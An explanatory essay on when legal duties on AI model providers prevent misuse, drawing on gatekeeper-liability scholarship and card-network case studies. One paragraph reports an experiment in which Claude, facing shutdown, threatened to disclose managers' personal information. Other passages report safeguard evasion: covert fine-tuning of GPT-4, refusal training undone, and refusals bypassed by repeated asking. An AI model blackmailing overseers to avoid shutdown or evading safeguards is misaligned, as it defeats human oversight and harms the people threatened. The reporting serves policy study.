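# When safety duties on AI model providers prevent downstream harm

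## Model providers, their customers and the duties in question

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that a company has trained on large amounts of text, images or other data, and that people can use for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. Most of these uses are lawful, but some customers use models to defraud people, make sexual images of people without their consent, or break into computer networks. Governments can pursue those customers directly. They can also place duties on the companies that supply the models, so that would-be fraudsters, for example, have their requests refused or their accounts closed.

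A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. Gatekeeper liability makes it legally responsible for wrongs it did not commit but could have prevented. Governments and courts applied this liability to payment companies and internet providers well before they turned to AI, and legal scholars have worked out conditions under which it should succeed. The question for AI is whether duties on model suppliers reduce harm, or mostly lead suppliers to turn away lawful users while wrongdoers find another supplier.

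*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's work with AI. An upstream model provider is a company that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others, and a downstream actor is anyone who builds on, modifies or uses that model. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models had about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 and more than 18,000 by the end of that year, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). A regulator would struggle to monitor 18,000 organisations but can monitor one supplier. This is why a chokepoint duty, which falls on the few suppliers through which an activity must pass, is appealing. The effectiveness of such a duty depends largely on whether the activity really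 must pass through those suppliers.

### From training to the end user

An AI model can pass through many parties, and Kimi K3 is one example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained it and released it in July 2026. Before the release, only Moonshot could choose its training data, test what it could do and decide whether to release it. Moonshot could not yet know who would use the model or for what.

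The next step was hosting, which means running the model on large computers and answering customers' requests over the internet. Fireworks AI, a company that runs other firms' models, offered Kimi K3 to business customers through Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). A hosting company handles each request and knows which account sent it, so it can refuse the request or close the account. Such an arrangement doesn't require the traffic to pass through Moonshot.

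Some customers adapt a model before they use it, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, as Faisal (2026) notes in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. Customers who adapt a model know what they changed but may know little about why the original model behaved as it did, and Williams and colleagues point out that they can weaken its safeguards unintentionally. The original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make.

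The application comes next, which is the product a person opens. Posit (2026), which makes data analysis software, added Kimi K3 to its Posit AI service in August and told users that it would not store their conversations unless they opted in. An application company with that policy can still screen messages as they arrive, but by default it has no stored conversations to search if someone complains later.

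The user, at the end of the chain, is often the only person who knows what the output is for. A request to find the weak points in a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the resulting imbalance between the roles that EU law distinguishes: model providers have more technical expertise and money, while the companies that build and deploy applications understand better how people use them. A duty on the model provider therefore falls on the party that knows the most about the model but the least about the customer's purpose, which is one reason to expect such duties to restrict lawful users too.

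One company can carry out several of the steps. OpenAI trains models, hosts them and runs the ChatGPT application, so it can see and stop nearly everything a user does in ChatGPT. It also stays involved when others adapt its models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models with their own legal data and sell the result to end users. OpenAI supplies the computers for the fine-tuning, and customers use the finished product as an online service.

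### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether a model is hosted or open-weight affects what a duty can achieve more than any other difference between models. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and run the model themselves.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty methods of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use against the documentation of four large suppliers, and found that fifteen are already based on commercial technology in production. The provider of a hosted model can tie requests to an account, filter the model's output, cap a customer's usage, suspend service and report a user to the police. Some of these measures depend on records that providers keep only briefly. As of May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring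 logs for 30 days by default and let some customers opt for no retention, while Google's standard period was 90 days.

These controls are imperfect. A provider can know which account sent a request without knowing who the person is, and a determined user can spread requests over many accounts. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers evaded OpenAI's checks and covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through the company's own interface until the model would act on harmful instructions. Still, a provider that discovers a fault in a hosted model can correct it for everybody.

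*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. People were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. If that model had turned out to have a dangerous fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

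Safeguards trained into a model's weights are included in every copy, but they are easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse. Sometimes no retraining is needed. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

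How much this matters depends on who wants to remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to do so. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models need expensive computers and expertise to run and modify, which limits their misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. But they also note that this limit fails when one skilled team removes the safeguards and publishes the modified model for ordinary users to download.

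A provider that plans to release weights must therefore take preventive measures beforehand. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never acquired. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences available, but note that a user can still give the model the missing information later. The provider can also release the model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote their framework, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access as a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot planned a much shorter interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, unveiling the model on October 23, 2026 and promising the weights for November 4, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

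Many customers would rather pay a hosting company than run a huge open-weight model themselves, so some users remain visible to a provider. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI's interface for developers handled at the end of March. Hosting companies and the websites that distribute weights can restrict access after the original developer has lost the power to do so, but they can do little about someone who already has the weights and a private machine to run them on.

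Lawful users value open weights for the same reasons that make them hard to police. Users can keep confidential data on their own premises, adapt the model to a specialised task, and rely on it without fear that the supplier will withdraw it. If a duty leads developers not to release weights, users lose these benefits, and an assessment of the duty should weigh that loss against any harm it prevents.

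### Five kinds of duty

Lawmakers and courts can impose five kinds of duty on a provider. The table gives an example of each and shows how well that duty works once a model's weights are public.

| Duty | Example | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test before release | A developer checks whether its model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and holds the model back if so | The provider can test again later and withdraw the model | The tests must cover versions without safeguards, because release is final |
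| Build in refusals | An image model declines to undress a person in a photograph | The provider can repair the refusals when users find a way round them | Anyone with the file can train the refusals away |
| Know and monitor customers | A provider checks a business customer's identity and watches for repeated attempts to write malicious software | The provider can do this | Only a hosting company can do this |
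| Act on notice | A victim reports an account that is making fake images of her, and the company closes it | The provider can end the user's access | A website can take down the file, but existing copies still work |
| Pay for harm afterwards | A court orders a provider to compensate the victim of a fraud | Logs may help to show what happened | The victim may be unable to show which model the fraudster used |

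Testing and refusals suit dangers that a developer can describe in advance. Monitoring can catch dangers the developer missed. Williams and colleagues consider, among other duties, requiring providers to watch for customers who fine-tune a model on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and to revoke their access. This reduces customers' privacy, because somebody has to inspect their activity, and most of them have done nothing wrong.

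A provider that acts on notice doesn't need to monitor generally, but someone must know about the harm and be able to trace it to a supplier. A woman who finds fake images of herself on a website may be able to do that, but a company whose network has gone down usually cannot tell which model, if any, the attacker used.

An advantage of liability for damages is that nobody needs to specify the danger beforehand. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, and also favour liability for addressing harm that has actually occurred rather than speculative risks. They object that it may give companies too little reason to reduce risks, and that a regulator may be unable to intervene directly against a dangerous modification. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues also treat it as unsettled who is responsible for harm when a third party has modified the model. The five duties can also be combined.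 For instance, a provider that faces damages has a reason to monitor, and the records it keeps make notices easier to act on.

All of this concerns misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do wrong. Harm that a model does on its own is a different problem, and Gardhouse and colleagues treat it separately. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a simulated company's email with a broad goal to pursue. Claude found messages saying that the managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Checking identities or closing accounts would not have prevented this, because no customer had asked for the blackmail. Pre-release testing can address both problems, but the theory of gatekeeping applies only to customers who intend harm.

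### Harm stopped, lawful use lost, misuse moved

Suppose a town has ten shops that sell equal amounts of spray paint, and the council orders eight of them to refuse anyone who looks likely to use it for graffiti. Coverage is the share of available supply that the duty reaches, here 80 percent. Over-blocking occurs when the duty leads suppliers to refuse lawful customers, such as a teenager who wants to repaint a bicycle. Displacement occurs when blocked wrongdoers switch to another supplier, method or place, such as the two remaining shops, marker pens or the next town.

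Suppose 100 would-be vandals try to buy paint, 80 of them from shops under the order. The shopkeepers recognise and refuse 60. If 45 of those 60 then buy paint elsewhere, the order has stopped 15 people, although the shops can report 60 refusals. Covering more shops does not guarantee a better result, because two shops outside the order with enough stock can serve everyone the other eight turn away.

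A safety duty that covers only some AI model providers can miss highly capable models. In a September 1, 2026 ranking of general ability, reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed, meaning that their makers kept the weights private, and the next four were open. A duty that applied only to makers of closed models would have missed those next four. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3.

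The gap appears wider for hacking. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the later GLM-5.3. A misuser who loses access to the best hosted model can move to a free one that is some months older. The duty can still help, because the older model may be too weak for the job and, as AISI points out, defenders can use the interval to prepare. But a duty on hosted models alone may only delay a given kind of misuse by months.

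Assessing a duty on a supplier requires estimating how much harm it prevented, how much lawful use it blocked, and how much misuse moved to suppliers or methods the duty does not cover. Suppliers usually publish figures that are easier to count, such as the number of accounts they closed or requests they refused. Those figures include lawful customers mistaken for wrongdoers, and wrongdoers who then opened an account with another supplier. Estimating the harm prevented requires evidence of what people did after a supplier refused their request or closed their account.

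## Gatekeeper liability theory and its conditions

Legal systems normally deter wrongs by punishing the people who commit them. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should also hold liable people who were neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries, but who might have prevented the wrong. He focused on gatekeepers, such as the accountant who must sign a company's accounts before it can sell shares to the public. An accountant who refuses to sign can stop a fraudulent sale before anyone loses money.

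A whistleblower, unlike a gatekeeper, prevents wrongs by telling someone about them. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) describes the difference in financial reporting. An auditor who finds false figures works with the company to correct them and, if that fails, resigns or withholds the signature, usually without telling outsiders why. A whistleblower reports the matter to the authorities or the public. An auditor can have both roles, because US law requires auditors to report illegal acts to the securities regulator if the company does not respond satisfactorily.

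An AI provider that closes a fraudster's account acts as a gatekeeper, and one that reports the fraudster to the police acts as a whistleblower. Closing the account works at once but leaves the fraudster free to open another elsewhere. A report stops nothing by itself, though it may lead to an arrest. The legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed requiring gatekeepers to report suspicious clients to regulators, on the model of the rules against money laundering. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that a gatekeeper would satisfy this duty by reporting, without also having to disrupt the wrongdoing. That could suit a provider that suspects a customer but isn't sure, since an investigator can look further before anyone loses access. However, lawful customers would come under investigation too.

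Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability makes sense only under four conditions:

- The penalties that a state can realistically impose on wrongdoers do not deter serious misconduct.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers are able and willing to stop it reliably, whatever other options wrongdoers have.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

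A gatekeeper's duty can fail even when it is badly needed, either because wrongdoers can go elsewhere or because the gatekeeper cannot tell them from lawful customers. Model providers face both problems.

### Wrongdoers beyond the law's reach

Economists generally want liability to fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) gives the example of a man who is thinking of posting a fake sex video. He can prevent the harm at no cost by not posting it, while the website would have to pay staff or buy software to find and remove it. If courts could always find the man and make him pay, they would not need to involve the website.

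The threat of liability often fails to deter wrongdoers because they are hard to catch and can't pay for the harm they cause. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) makes this argument about people who write computer viruses, who send their messages by convoluted routes and program viruses to lie idle until they are hard to trace. A prominent virus could do damage estimated in the billions of dollars, far more than its creator could pay. Prison is an alternative, but if the police catch very few offenders, only extremely long sentences would deter the rest, and juries hesitate to impose those for non-violent crimes. A fraudster who uses a language model from abroad under a false name presents the same difficulty.

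Lichtman and Posner also show when a duty on a third party adds nothing. Suppose a delivery driver is easy to find and can pay for any accident. The driver and the employer will then agree on vehicle inspections or drug tests, no matter which of them the law makes liable. If the driver has no money, the employer can leave the liability with the driver, and the victim goes without compensation. A model provider can likewise write into its terms that customers must pay for any harm they do. The provider could recover money under that clause from a bank, but not from an anonymous account holder. The case for a duty on providers is therefore weaker where the customer is an established business with assets.

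Even when the wrongdoer is out of reach, the model provider may not be the right party to hold liable instead. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, notes that makers of computers, browsers and modems are also candidates for liability when people misuse the internet, and that liability should extend only to parties who can prevent misconduct at a reasonably low cost. With AI, the reachable party who can prevent harm at the lowest cost differs from harm to harm. An email service has access to a scam message's sender, link and number of recipients, while the model that drafted the text may have had access to none of these. A company hosting an image model has access to both the photograph a user uploads and the instruction to undress the woman in it. The woman herself can do nothing beforehand. The owner of a flawed program can often stop an attack by installing an update.

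Holding one party liable can also make others careless. Lichtman and Posner consider the objection that subscribers would neglect antivirus software if internet providers had to pay for infections. They reply that traffic law faces the same problem, and that courts respond by weighing a pedestrian's own carelessness without making drivers immune. A court could similarly reduce the damages a company recovers from a model provider if the company had ignored a known flaw in its network for a year.

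### Providers' own reasons to police their customers

A duty is unnecessary if providers would do the same work without it. That depends largely on who the victims are. Spier and Van Loo distinguish a platform's users from bystanders. Users who fear harm leave or spend less time on the platform, so it has a commercial reason to protect them, although a weaker one if they cannot judge the danger. Bystanders cannot put this pressure on the platform. When fake sexual images of Taylor Swift circulated on social media, she could not have avoided the harm by staying off it. Spier and Van Loo compare the platform to a factory that pollutes its neighbourhood and consider the case for liability strongest when the victims are bystanders.

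Most victims of AI misuse are bystanders in this sense. People who receive scam letters, women depicted in fake images and companies whose networks attackers break into usually have no contract with the provider of the model used against them. The fraudster pays that provider the same fee as any other user. Spier and Van Loo write that platforms also profit from wrongdoers because provocative material holds other users' attention and attracts advertising. This applies less to a model provider that earns its money from subscriptions, since other subscribers don't see the fraudster's output.

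Providers may still police misuse to protect their reputations or to keep business customers who dislike scandal. A working paper whose abstract appeared on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2012) made a similar point against Lichtman and Posner. Its author agreed that they had applied the standard economics correctly, but argued that they had overlooked the informal institutions through which internet providers already enforced rules on preventing, punishing and redressing harm from malicious software.

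If that is right, legal liability for internet providers would have added less than Lichtman and Posner expected. The argument applies only partly to AI. Internet providers must exchange traffic to function, and malicious software on one network soon harms customers on others, so providers have both a reason and a means to discipline a careless one. A model provider whose customers use its model to write scam letters does no comparable damage to its rivals.

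### Alternatives open to wrongdoers

Kraakman's hardest condition for a model provider to meet is that the gatekeeper can stop the wrong whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) explains why some gatekeepers have more power than others. A company pays its auditor and can hire another if the auditor refuses to sign. Facebook has more power over the developers who build apps on its network, because losing access can ruin them. Van Loo describes US agencies using this power by requiring large firms to inspect their business partners and drop those who break the law. Card networks had similar power over sellers of counterfeit software and drugs, who needed a way to take payment.

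A model provider resembles the auditor in that the misuser is a paying customer who can leave. How much the misuser loses by leaving depends on the task. Someone looking for undiscovered flaws in well-defended software may need the best model available, and could fail with one that is months behind. Someone who wants a scam letter in fluent English can get it from dozens of models, including free ones. A provider with the same duty in both cases may therefore be an effective gatekeeper against the hacker but not the scammer.

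Kraakman also requires that gatekeepers be willing to carry out their duty. A large provider with a reputation to protect will probably comply with a duty to refuse certain customers. A small hosting company that earns most of its income from customers larger companies rejected has a strong financial incentive not to comply, and may operate from a country that won't enforce the duty.

Technology can remove the gatekeeper. Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost a copyright case in the US Supreme Court. Yet Zittrain observes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software. Newer programs connected users' computers directly to one another, often leaving no central website or service for a court to shut down. A developer that publishes a model's weights likewise gives up its ability to refuse requests.

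A court might still hold a developer liable for giving up control of its model by releasing the weights. Lichtman and Posner want courts to be sceptical of anyone who escapes responsibility by choosing not to have control, such as taxi companies that place each cab in a separate corporation. Their argument would apply well to a model provider that deleted its records to avoid learning of misuse. It applies less well to open weights, because people want them for reasons unrelated to liability, such as keeping confidential data on their own machines. A court would have to weigh those benefits, which have no equivalent in the taxi case.

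### The cost of telling customers apart

In April 2000 the rock group Metallica sued Yale University because students were using the file-sharing program Napster over its network, and Yale blocked the program. Hamdani uses this case to explain why gatekeepers tend to block too much. Students got most of the benefit from the files they exchanged, lawful or not, while Yale faced the lawsuit, so a university threatened with full liability gives great weight to the legal risk and little to what its students lose.

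Hamdani illustrates the problem with a company that hosts customers' websites for a fixed fee. Each photograph on a site is worth 200 to the customer. One photograph in ten infringes someone's copyright, and each infringement causes 1,000 in harm. The company can buy either of two filters, both costing 20 per photograph. The lenient filter removes half the infringing photographs and no lawful ones. The strict filter removes 60 percent of the infringing photographs but also 10 percent of the lawful ones. The table gives the average result per photograph, counting the value of infringing photographs to the customer, as Hamdani does.

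| | No filter | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the photographs that remain | 200 | 190 | 170 |
| Cost of the filter | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harm from remaining infringements | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Net value to society | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Cost to a host liable for all the harm | 100 | 70 | 60 |

The lenient filter is best for society, but the host chooses the strict one because it has to pay for infringements that slip through and loses nothing when the filter removes a lawful photograph. A customer who ran the website on her own computer and faced the same liability would choose the lenient filter, because the lost photographs would be hers.

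The host's interests must closely match the customer's before it will choose the lenient filter. With Hamdani's numbers, it would have to receive more than half of each photograph's value, because with a share k the lenient filter would cost it 70 + 10k and the strict filter 60 + 30k. A model provider that charges five cents for an answer worth several dollars to the customer receives far less than half the value. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee has even less reason to answer a doubtful request, because each answer uses computing time and brings in no extra money.

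In principle, the customer could solve this by paying the host to use the lenient filter, which is worth 20 more to the customer and costs the host only 10 more. Hamdani gives several reasons why this rarely happens. The customer may not be able to observe what the filter does. For example, Microsoft's Hotmail service blocked some outgoing emails for months before users learned that it was doing so deliberately. A host that promises light monitoring also gives its opponents evidence to use in court. And customers choose a host mainly for its price and speed rather than its filter, just as students do not choose a university for its internet connection.

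Competition probably restrains AI providers more than it restrained Hotmail, because users usually see a refusal at once and can try another model within minutes. But a provider known for refusing little will attract people who misuse its models, and under full liability it would have to pay for the harm they do.

Lichtman and Posner think Hamdani has misdescribed the problem. In any competitive market, sellers earn little from the last customer, and buyers who would have paid more keep some of the value. Internet access is different because a subscriber also benefits other people, including friends, merchants and advertisers, who do not pay the internet provider. If liability raises the price and drives such a subscriber away, they argue, the government should subsidise the subscription. Restaurants also bring customers to neighbouring shops, but they should still have to follow the health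 code. Lichtman and Posner add that viruses drive subscribers away too, and do so indiscriminately, while a liable provider can charge more to the customers who pose the greatest risk.

A subsidy is a good answer where the danger is a higher price, but a less convincing one where the danger is an inaccurate filter. It can persuade a security researcher to keep paying for a model, but the researcher will still receive refusals, and the provider will still prefer the strict filter unless enough customers notice and leave. How much lawful use a duty prevents therefore depends on the rule courts use to decide when a provider must pay.

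### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a provider pays for the harm its customers do however careful it has been. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. (US courts also consider what a supplier knew and intended, a question at the centre of the Supreme Court case *Cox v. Sony*.)

Economists have generally preferred strict liability for people who cause harm directly. Hamdani explains that a court then needs to know only how much harm occurred, and the defendant, who knows more about the available precautions, can decide which are worth their cost. This reasoning depends on the defendant receiving the full benefit of its own activity. A gatekeeper does not receive the full benefit of the activity it allows, so strict liability for the full harm makes it block too much.

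Smaller penalties would not solve this on Hamdani's figures. Whatever the penalty, the strict filter lets through fewer infringements for the same 20, so a host on a fixed fee always prefers it to the lenient one. If the penalty falls below about 333 per infringement, the host stops filtering altogether. Reduced penalties can work only if the gatekeeper loses money on each item it removes, as an auction site does when it takes a percentage of every sale. Research by Spier and Xinyu Hua, cited by Spier and Van Loo, similarly identifies a platform's pricing as a key factor in whether strict liability or negligence gives it better incentives.

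A negligence rule could produce a better result in the photograph example. If a court accepted the lenient filter as reasonable care, a host that installed it would no longer have to pay for the infringements it missed. The strict filter would still cost 20 and save the host nothing further. But the court has to know which filter is reasonable. Hamdani suggests that a regulator could set the standard instead, and notes that courts and regulators differ in how well they can keep up with changing technology. Keeping up is a serious problem for AI, where a filter that was reasonable in January may be easy to evade by June.

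The two rules also differ in how they treat harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Lichtman and Posner see some appeal in making a supplier pay for such harm. If one type of internet connection spread more viruses than another, liability would raise its price and move customers to the safer type. But they doubt that this alone justifies liability for internet providers, because a provider would pay for the harm its subscribers do without being paid for the good they do. The same doubt applies to a general-purpose model, which may help with a thousand medical questions for each scam it assists. Hamdani likewise assumes that internet providers should not bear losses they cannot prevent.

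Liability can discourage detection as well. Cunningham reports that auditors have long resisted the job of looking for fraud, and notes that gatekeepers may fear becoming liable for a task once they show they can perform it. Similarly, an AI provider that builds a good scam detector might be sued over every scam the detector missed, while a rival that never looked could plead ignorance. To avoid this, a court applying a negligence rule would have to ask what a careful provider would have found, whether or not the defendant had looked.

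Liability may make companies withdraw useful services. Spier and Van Loo argue that this danger should influence the choice between strict liability and negligence and the size of the damages, but that it does not justify exempting platforms from liability altogether. They also consider automated monitoring cheap enough to have weakened the old case for immunity. That is plausible for a platform looking for copies of a known video, but less certain for a model provider, whose customers ask for things that nobody has written before.

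### Harm that a model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argued that whether an output does harm usually depends on circumstances the model has no access to. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, the practice of tricking people into revealing passwords or sending money. The text may be the same in both cases, with the malicious part in a link or attachment the sender adds later. They compared trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can misuse, and concluded that the main defences belong outside the model, such as in email filters.

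If requests for phishing emails and marketing emails look identical, a model provider fails Kraakman's requirement of detecting misconduct at a reasonable cost. The provider will give both requests the same answer, so it can refuse more phishing emails only by refusing more marketing emails. A better filter wouldn't help, because the request doesn't contain the information that separates the two.

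The objection is strongest for ordinary writing and computer code, where lawful and unlawful requests often look alike, and weaker where the request itself reveals its purpose. For example, a request to remove the clothes from an uploaded photograph of a classmate is wrongful in almost any circumstances. The objection also concerns the information available to a model in a single request, but a duty would fall on a company, which may know much more.

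Lichtman and Posner pointed to this kind of knowledge in 2004. Banks detect stolen credit cards by noticing purchases that do not fit the customer's habits. Lichtman and Posner argued that an internet provider could similarly build a profile of each subscriber's normal use and look for departures from it, such as a sudden burst of activity or the same code attached to many outgoing emails. The provider could then phone the subscriber to ask what was happening, or slow the connection, rather than cut it off immediately.

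The provider of a hosted model can also look for signs of misuse across a customer's requests. A single request for a letter from a bank about a blocked account is weak evidence of misuse. The evidence is much stronger if an account opened yesterday has since requested 4,000 such letters, each to a different person and in the name of a different bank. Rewording the same request after each refusal is also strong evidence. The provider could ask such a customer for identification before closing the account, so that a lawful customer loses some time rather than access to the service.

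Lichtman and Posner recognised that such monitoring threatens privacy. They suggested that internet providers might record the size and timing of messages but not their content, and that officials should need a court order to see the records. They also accepted that some monitoring is not worthwhile. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by studying everyone's calling patterns, but the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would probably outweigh the benefit.

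Usage patterns do not reveal every kind of misuse. A person who needs only one answer or one fake image leaves no pattern, and a group can hide its pattern by using many accounts. When an application company uses a model, the model provider may see thousands of people's requests under a single account, and only the application company can tell which requests came from whom. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, there is no account to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore remains serious for occasional misuse and for open weights, but is much weaker for large-scale misuse of a hosted model.

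### A worked example

A simple inequality can show how these considerations combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Kraakman or the other scholars. A duty is worth having if

M·c·b·h·(1 − d·s) > L·f·v + K

The left side is the harm the duty prevents, and the right side is the value of the lawful use it blocks plus K, the provider's cost of complying. The table defines the other symbols and works through two cases. In the first, misusers have few good alternatives to the model and are fairly easy to recognise. In the second, they have many good alternatives and look much like lawful customers.

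| Symbol | Meaning | Few alternatives | Many alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | Attempts at misuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| c | Coverage | 1 | 1 |
| b | Share of covered attempts that providers block | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| h | Average harm per attempt | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| d | Share of blocked misusers who go elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| s | Their success elsewhere, relative to success with the model | 0.4 | 0.9 |
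| L | Lawful uses | 10 million | 10 million |
| f | False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| v | Value lost per wrongful block | $100 | $100 |
| | **Harm prevented** | **$7.2 million** | **$1.71 million** |
| | **Lawful use lost** | **$1 million** | **$10 million** |

In both cases, providers block 900 attempts that would have caused $9 million in harm. With few alternatives, half the blocked misusers go elsewhere and are 40 percent as successful, so 20 percent of the harm happens anyway and the duty prevents $7.2 million. It passes the test if compliance costs less than $6.2 million. With many alternatives, 81 percent of the harm happens anyway. The duty prevents $1.71 million in harm and costs lawful users $10 million, so it fails even if compliance is free. Because coverage is complete in both cases, the displaced misusers must turn to other methods, such as writing the scam themselves.

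Lawful uses outnumber attempts at misuse by 10,000 to one here, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent produces 10,000 wrongful blocks alongside the 900 correct ones. At 1 percent, there are 100,000 wrongful blocks, which make up more than 99 percent of all blocks. With few alternatives, the duty stops being worthwhile once the false-positive rate passes 0.72 percent, even before counting compliance costs. Evidence from a whole account can lower this rate without letting more misuse through.

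The severity of the harm matters just as much. If the harm per attempt in the case with many alternatives rises from $10,000 to $1 million, the duty prevents $171 million of harm at the same $10 million cost to lawful users. The duty breaks even when the harm is about $58,500 per attempt. A filter that would be unjustified for scam letters could be sensible for requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, even if most of the people it blocked found another way.

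Halving coverage (c) halves the harm prevented if d and s stay the same. But d and s are likely to rise as coverage falls, because blocked misusers have better alternatives, so the harm prevented would probably fall by more than half.

A provider under strict liability would calculate differently. In the case with many alternatives, the filter cuts the harm done through its own service from $10 million to $1 million, saving it $9 million in damages. It is not liable for the $7.29 million of harm that blocked misusers go on to do by other means. If it earns a profit of $1 on each lawful use, the 100,000 wrongful blocks cost it $100,000, although they cost its customers $10 million. The provider would install the filter, and society would be $8.29 million worse off before compliance costs.

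## Card networks against sellers of cigarettes, counterfeit software and drugs

Websites that sell untaxed cigarettes, counterfeit software or prescription drugs without a prescription can operate from almost anywhere, but most of their customers want to pay by card. Starting in 2005, American officials asked card companies to stop serving these sellers, and trademark owners later did the same. Researchers could count the sellers, buy from them and trace the banks that received the money, so these campaigns are unusually good evidence of what wrongdoers do after a gatekeeper refuses them.

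### How a card payment reaches the seller

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes five parties to a payment by Visa or Mastercard. The buyer gives a card number to the seller, who passes it with the price to the acquiring bank, where the seller has an account. The acquiring bank sends a request through the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the buyer the card. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside and typically transfers it to the acquiring bank about a day later. Companies called payment processors often handle the transactions or recruit sellers for the acquiring bank.

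To stop a seller, a card network works through the seller's acquiring bank. The network forbids banks from serving certain businesses. It can fine a bank that breaks this rule or, as a last resort, take away the bank's right to open accounts for sellers.

The acquiring bank also has its own reasons for caution, because buyers can dispute a charge months later, and if the seller has disappeared by then, the bank has to cover the refund. Many banks therefore refuse risky businesses such as online pharmacies. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2 percent of each sale for card processing, while a high-risk seller might pay 10 percent or more. The bank also commonly holds back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller with card sales of $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account after a complaint of crime.

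This is why McCoy and colleagues considered the bank a better target than the website. A seller can replace a suspended domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank can take weeks and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in lost revenue. Sellers also had few banks to choose from. In an earlier study by the same research group, three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95 percent of spam emails.

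For a fraudster, losing an account with an AI provider is usually more like losing a domain name than losing a bank account, because the account is cheap to replace. A provider could make replacement more expensive by requiring a deposit, but lawful customers would have to pay it too.

### The 2005 agreements on cigarettes

*Effectiveness of State and Federal Government Agreements* (Ribisl, Williams and colleagues, 2011) studied the first of these campaigns. Online cigarette shops undercut ordinary shops by avoiding state taxes, and 78 percent advertised their cigarettes as tax-free. Few checked buyers' ages properly. An economist told Congress that state and local governments had lost $552.4 million to online cigarette sales in one year. States had tried to pursue the sellers and to collect the tax from buyers, but had little success because many sellers operated from tribal lands, duty-free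 zones or other countries. These sales clearly met Kraakman's first condition for gatekeeper liability, that penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter them.

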